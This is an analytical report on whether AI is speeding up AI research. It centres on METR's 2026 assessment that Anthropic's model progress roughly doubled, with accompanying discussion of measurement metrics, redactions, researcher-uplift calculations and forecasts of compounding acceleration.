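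The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding tools has grown 100-fold, but this measures how much its researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it. OpenAI and Google have both measured the length of tasks their models can complete on internal work, which is closer to research than most public benchmarks are. A single measurement shows only the level at one time, so detecting a change of pace would require repeated measurements with the same tasks and method.

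Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026, covering how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and whether human oversight is keeping up. The table lists the metrics most relevant to pace alongside published figures.

| Proposed metric | What it could show | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skill | Whether AI could take over more of the work | Anthropic's code-optimisation test |
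| Trials comparing people with and without AI | Gains on particular tasks | METR's trials, outside the developers |
| Staff surveys | Gains across a whole job | Anthropic's polls |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work AI has replaced, and what now limits progress | None in *When AI builds itself* |
| Number of researchers | Whether hiring explains a faster pace | None in *When AI builds itself* |
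| Distribution of compute | How much goes to experiments, training and AI workers | OpenAI's figure for coding tools |
| Share of research spending on capital rather than people | How far companies have replaced labour | None in *When AI builds itself* |

Anthropic has published most about what its models can do and how productive its staff feel, and least about the inputs that would help explain a change of pace. Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful. In Kwa's model, researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if σ is 0.5 and 83% if σ is 2, so even a rough figure for coding time would show whether other work has become the bottleneck. Data on hiring and experiment compute would help separate AI's contribution from the effect of a larger research budget. Chan and colleagues think companies could track headcount, compute and capital share relatively easily.

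They also recommend tracking safety research separately from capabilities research. AI may speed up capabilities research more because capabilities results are easier to measure, and a single figure for the whole company would hide the difference.

Commercial secrecy is an obstacle because a breakdown of compute could reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive metrics only with auditors or key government officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies but could mislead readers about pace. If one developer doubled its speed while four others didn't change, the average would rise by only 20%. The total could also speed up even though no company had, as with AI companies' revenue. Whoever receives the reports would need a separate series for each company, with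 definitions that stay the same from quarter to quarter.

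## METR's 2026 investigation inside Anthropic

METR's investigation at Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to an outside audit of how fast a developer is progressing. The assessment, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

### What METR could see

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material, which also includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its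 staff, and forecasts for a future model.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that wasn't public. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on scores that Anthropic measured.

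Those scores were still the most useful addition to the public record, because a company's staff may use a model for months before outsiders see it, and outsiders may never see it at all. For each model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date it became available to most employees.

### Two years of progress in one

METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of refits of METR's graph by a LessWrong reader, suggests that the new trend is about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15. After twelve months, AECI would be nearly 14 points higher on the new trend than on the old one, far more than the usual error in a single score.

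The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Under METR's different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lewis raised the same problem with the public index. If the scale is stretched near the top, steady progress looks like acceleration.

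AECI alone is therefore weak evidence for a factor of exactly two. METR's overall conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, also draws on evidence METR could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### Break date, baseline and unreleased models

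The break date matters much less here than it did in Anthropic's April system card, where moving it by ten weeks changed the slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.28. With a full year of later data, the newest models are about 13.7 points above the old trend. A line that leaves the old trend in October 2025 and reaches them has 1.9 times the old slope. Starting the line three months earlier lowers the ratio to 1.7, and starting it three months later raises it to 2.2.

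The baseline is a bigger concern because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025. A slow spell can inflate the ratio both by lowering the old slope and by raising the new one if progress then catches up. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year rather than 15, the current pace is 1.6 times normal. METR's baseline covers nineteen months, rather than the twelve Cotra describes, so it is less sensitive to a brief slow spell.

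The unreleased models are the main reason to believe that the slope changed. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once at Claude Mythos Preview and then rose at the old pace. That jump was about 5.8 points, less than half of the current gap. Adding the newer internal models also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in Anthropic's earlier analysis, to 1.9.

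A jump and a change of slope could both have happened. When dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models and allowed a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raised the ratio to 1.69. These fits describe the past year nearly as well as METR's single bend, but they imply slower future progress, about 25 points a year instead of 29. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times normal for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

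The internal models also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. On METR's graph, two of them, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models. dprkay infers that each is another version of the public model with the same date. If so, its errors are probably similar to that model's.

### Why other developers' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would mean that part of the later rise wasn't real. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores would be a poor guide to real progress and the estimate from Anthropic's models alone would be more reliable.

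The two figures could also differ without any measurement error. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, well before Anthropic's, so the industry's best score was already rising quickly during METR's baseline period. Some of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 then went into catching up with OpenAI, which doesn't raise the industry's best score. If this is the main reason for the difference, both figures are correct, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry.

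### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures, and an increase large enough to be the cause would be hard to miss. By a rough calculation, if training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, Anthropic would have had to increase training compute about 61-fold in one year to double the pace of progress through compute alone.

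This rules out a lasting change in the growth of training compute. It doesn't rule out more researchers, more chips for experiments, or an unusually large share of that compute for one model, such as Mythos Preview.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The public evidence for this is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. In the informal polls, staff also reported large gains, but METR gave the polls little weight. METR's other reasons are redacted.

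Estimating AI's share of the change is harder than fitting a trend to the scores, because it requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

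If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.7. Without AI, Anthropic would have been moving 1.2 times as fast as before, and 2/1.2 is about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts AI's contribution at 1.7 times.

The main rival explanation, which nostalgebraist proposed, is that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because agents were not good enough then.

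METR accepts part of this. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then. METR's account requires AI to have replaced the original cause without an obvious change in the trend. That could happen if the early gains from a new method faded while AI tools improved, but it would be a coincidence. If dprkay is right that the pace rose in stages, METR's account doesn't require this coincidence.

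METR saw data on reinforcement learning, so it could test nostalgebraist's explanation much better than outside critics could. But at least one person with inside knowledge disagreed with METR's emphasis. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher in the assessment who favoured a non-AI factor as the explanation, though the factor's name is redacted.

### What readers cannot check

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose where redactions mattered. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The most important gaps are these:

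| Redacted material | What readers cannot check |
|---|---|
| Most of the evidence METR found most informative, including support for the acceleration beyond AECI | Why METR settled on about 2 when the index allows 1.1 to 2.9 |
| More detailed estimates of the acceleration | How the overall figure breaks down |
| The non-AI factors in late 2025 | What started the acceleration |
| Reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration | The estimate of 80% |
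| Analysis of several possible bottlenecks | Whether anything will soon stop the pace from rising further |

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, gave a similar reason in a public reply that Brinsa quotes. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was making the company's research faster, though it was difficult to determine by how much. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

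The reason is credible, because a detailed account of what made Anthropic faster would help its competitors. It is also a reason to show the evidence to someone other than the public. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would give lawmakers the full assessment without giving it to other developers.

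### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher uplift

If AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

The first step isolates algorithmic progress. If training compute grows as before, efficiency has to provide the whole increase in pace:

speed-up in efficiency progress = 1 + (p − 1) / s

Here p is the overall speed-up and s is the share of normal progress that comes from efficiency. With p = 2, the result is 3 if s is 1/2 and 2.5 if s is 2/3. Cotra uses a wider range of 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

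The second step converts this speed-up into labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that neither can fully replace the other (a Cobb-Douglas model). If experiment compute is unchanged, efficiency progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives a researcher uplift of 4 to 9.

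The third step accounts for diminishing returns, which raises the estimate to perhaps 10. Cotra means a tenfold serial uplift, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, no matter how many.

The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result of the first two steps. It uses 2.5 to 3 for the speed-up in efficiency progress, without Cotra's extra allowance.

| Assumption | Required uplift |
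|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions, with AI causing the whole doubling | 6.3 to 9 |
| The pace rose only 1.3 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| The pace rose 3 times | 16 to 25 |
| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Efficiency normally provides only 42% of progress | 11 |
| Experiment compute is twice what its old trend implies | 3.1 to 4.5 |
| Labour has two thirds of the weight, compute one third | 4.0 to 5.2 |
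| Labour has one third of the weight, compute two thirds | 16 to 27 |
| Labour and compute are good substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 4.5 to 5.8 |
| Labour and compute are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | Impossible |

The required uplift depends most on the size of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and over that range the required uplift rises from about 2 to 25. The weight on labour matters almost as much, and nobody has measured it well.

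If research labor and experiment compute were poor substitutes, with σ at 0.5, research effort could at most double however fast the researchers became, which is too little to double the overall pace. A doubled pace caused mainly by AI is therefore hard to reconcile with such a low σ, unless experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

Diminishing returns could raise the required uplift above Cotra's round figure of 10. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year and AI doubles that pace. After six months, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would have been, and further gains are harder to find. If the returns to research are 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues used, the required uplift rises from 4 to 12. If the returns are 2, close to one estimate for language models, it rises only to 7.

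But if AI triples the pace of efficiency progress, the top of Cotra's range, the same six months raise the required uplift from 9 to between 27 and 81. These figures are hard to believe, even compared with the twelvefold gain that staff reported. Either efficiency progress has sped up by closer to two times than three, diminishing returns are weaker than in the standard model, or the AI-driven part of the acceleration is only a few months old.

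Under the same assumptions, hiring is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, though it could explain the fifth that METR doesn't credit to AI. If Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its old growth trend would have given it, and nothing else changed, the company's overall pace would rise by 21% to 28%. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one thought it was probably the biggest factor.

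### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic said in November that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on what must double. METR's estimate of about a twofold speedup, caused mainly by AI, fits the policy's wording, which concerns the overall pace.

Anthropic's August statement compared the present pace with the pace without AI. By that measure, METR's figures give a factor of only about 1.7, so "not yet by a factor of 2" might still have been literally true in October, even though the company had roughly doubled its pace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

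The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent this over the next twelve months, which supports Cotra's view. But METR was not confident in this finding, and the supporting analysis is largely redacted.

### Will the pace keep rising?

Cotra argues that if AI-driven acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also shortened their forecasts sharply. They calculate that the current AI-driven pace is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier takeoff scenario. They all now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this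 update, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

For the second question, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

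- *From better models to more research labour.* The uplift grew a great deal during what was only about two years' worth of ordinary progress, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.
- *From more labour to more research effort.* The pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. Davidson finds a more moderate view plausible, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, and METR's findings don't test it.
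- *From more effort to better models.* If factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration, progress may have been easier than expected, so this stage looks slightly stronger too.

Davidson concludes that it could still go either way.

A rough calculation supports this caution. If the uplift went from nothing to tenfold while AECI rose by 29 points, each point made researchers about 8% more productive. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop needs 15% a point to sustain itself. Points on the two indices may not be equal, but the gap is large, and it would be larger if some of the uplift came before October 2025. Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace with a loop only about half as strong as it must be to sustain itself. The loop could strengthen as AI takes over more kinds of work.

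METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the main parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

Cost may also limit how long AI use can keep growing. OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' AI use, and dprkay reads them as showing that use doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Three more doublings would bring that to $60,000 a day. The cost to OpenAI is probably much lower than the price it charges customers, but even at a tenth of that price, dprkay thinks OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings. More efficient use of AI could postpone the limit.

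AECI should show fairly soon whether the acceleration is compounding. At a constant 29 points a year, the index will rise 29 points by October 2027. If the pace doubles over that year, the index will rise about 42 points. The two cases would differ by less than three points after six months, which one noisy score could hide, but by about 13 after a year. Anthropic would see this well before anyone outside the company.

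### One company and well-specified tasks

METR's estimate applies to tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks, in which case its estimate overstates the change. This is a serious possibility, because developers can train most easily on work with checkable results, and because models did much worse on the judgment tasks in METR's November collection. The doubled pace could still matter for AI research, which includes a lot of well-specified work, but researchers would still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

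It is also unclear how far the result applies to other developers. Anthropic's acceleration could be specific to the company, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, or it could happen at any developer with strong AI. A similar investigation at OpenAI would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's pace should have changed little since October 2025 if Anthropic was mainly catching up in reinforcement learning, but it should have increased if AI assistance was the main cause, since OpenAI's models are about as capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he supported the idea of giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
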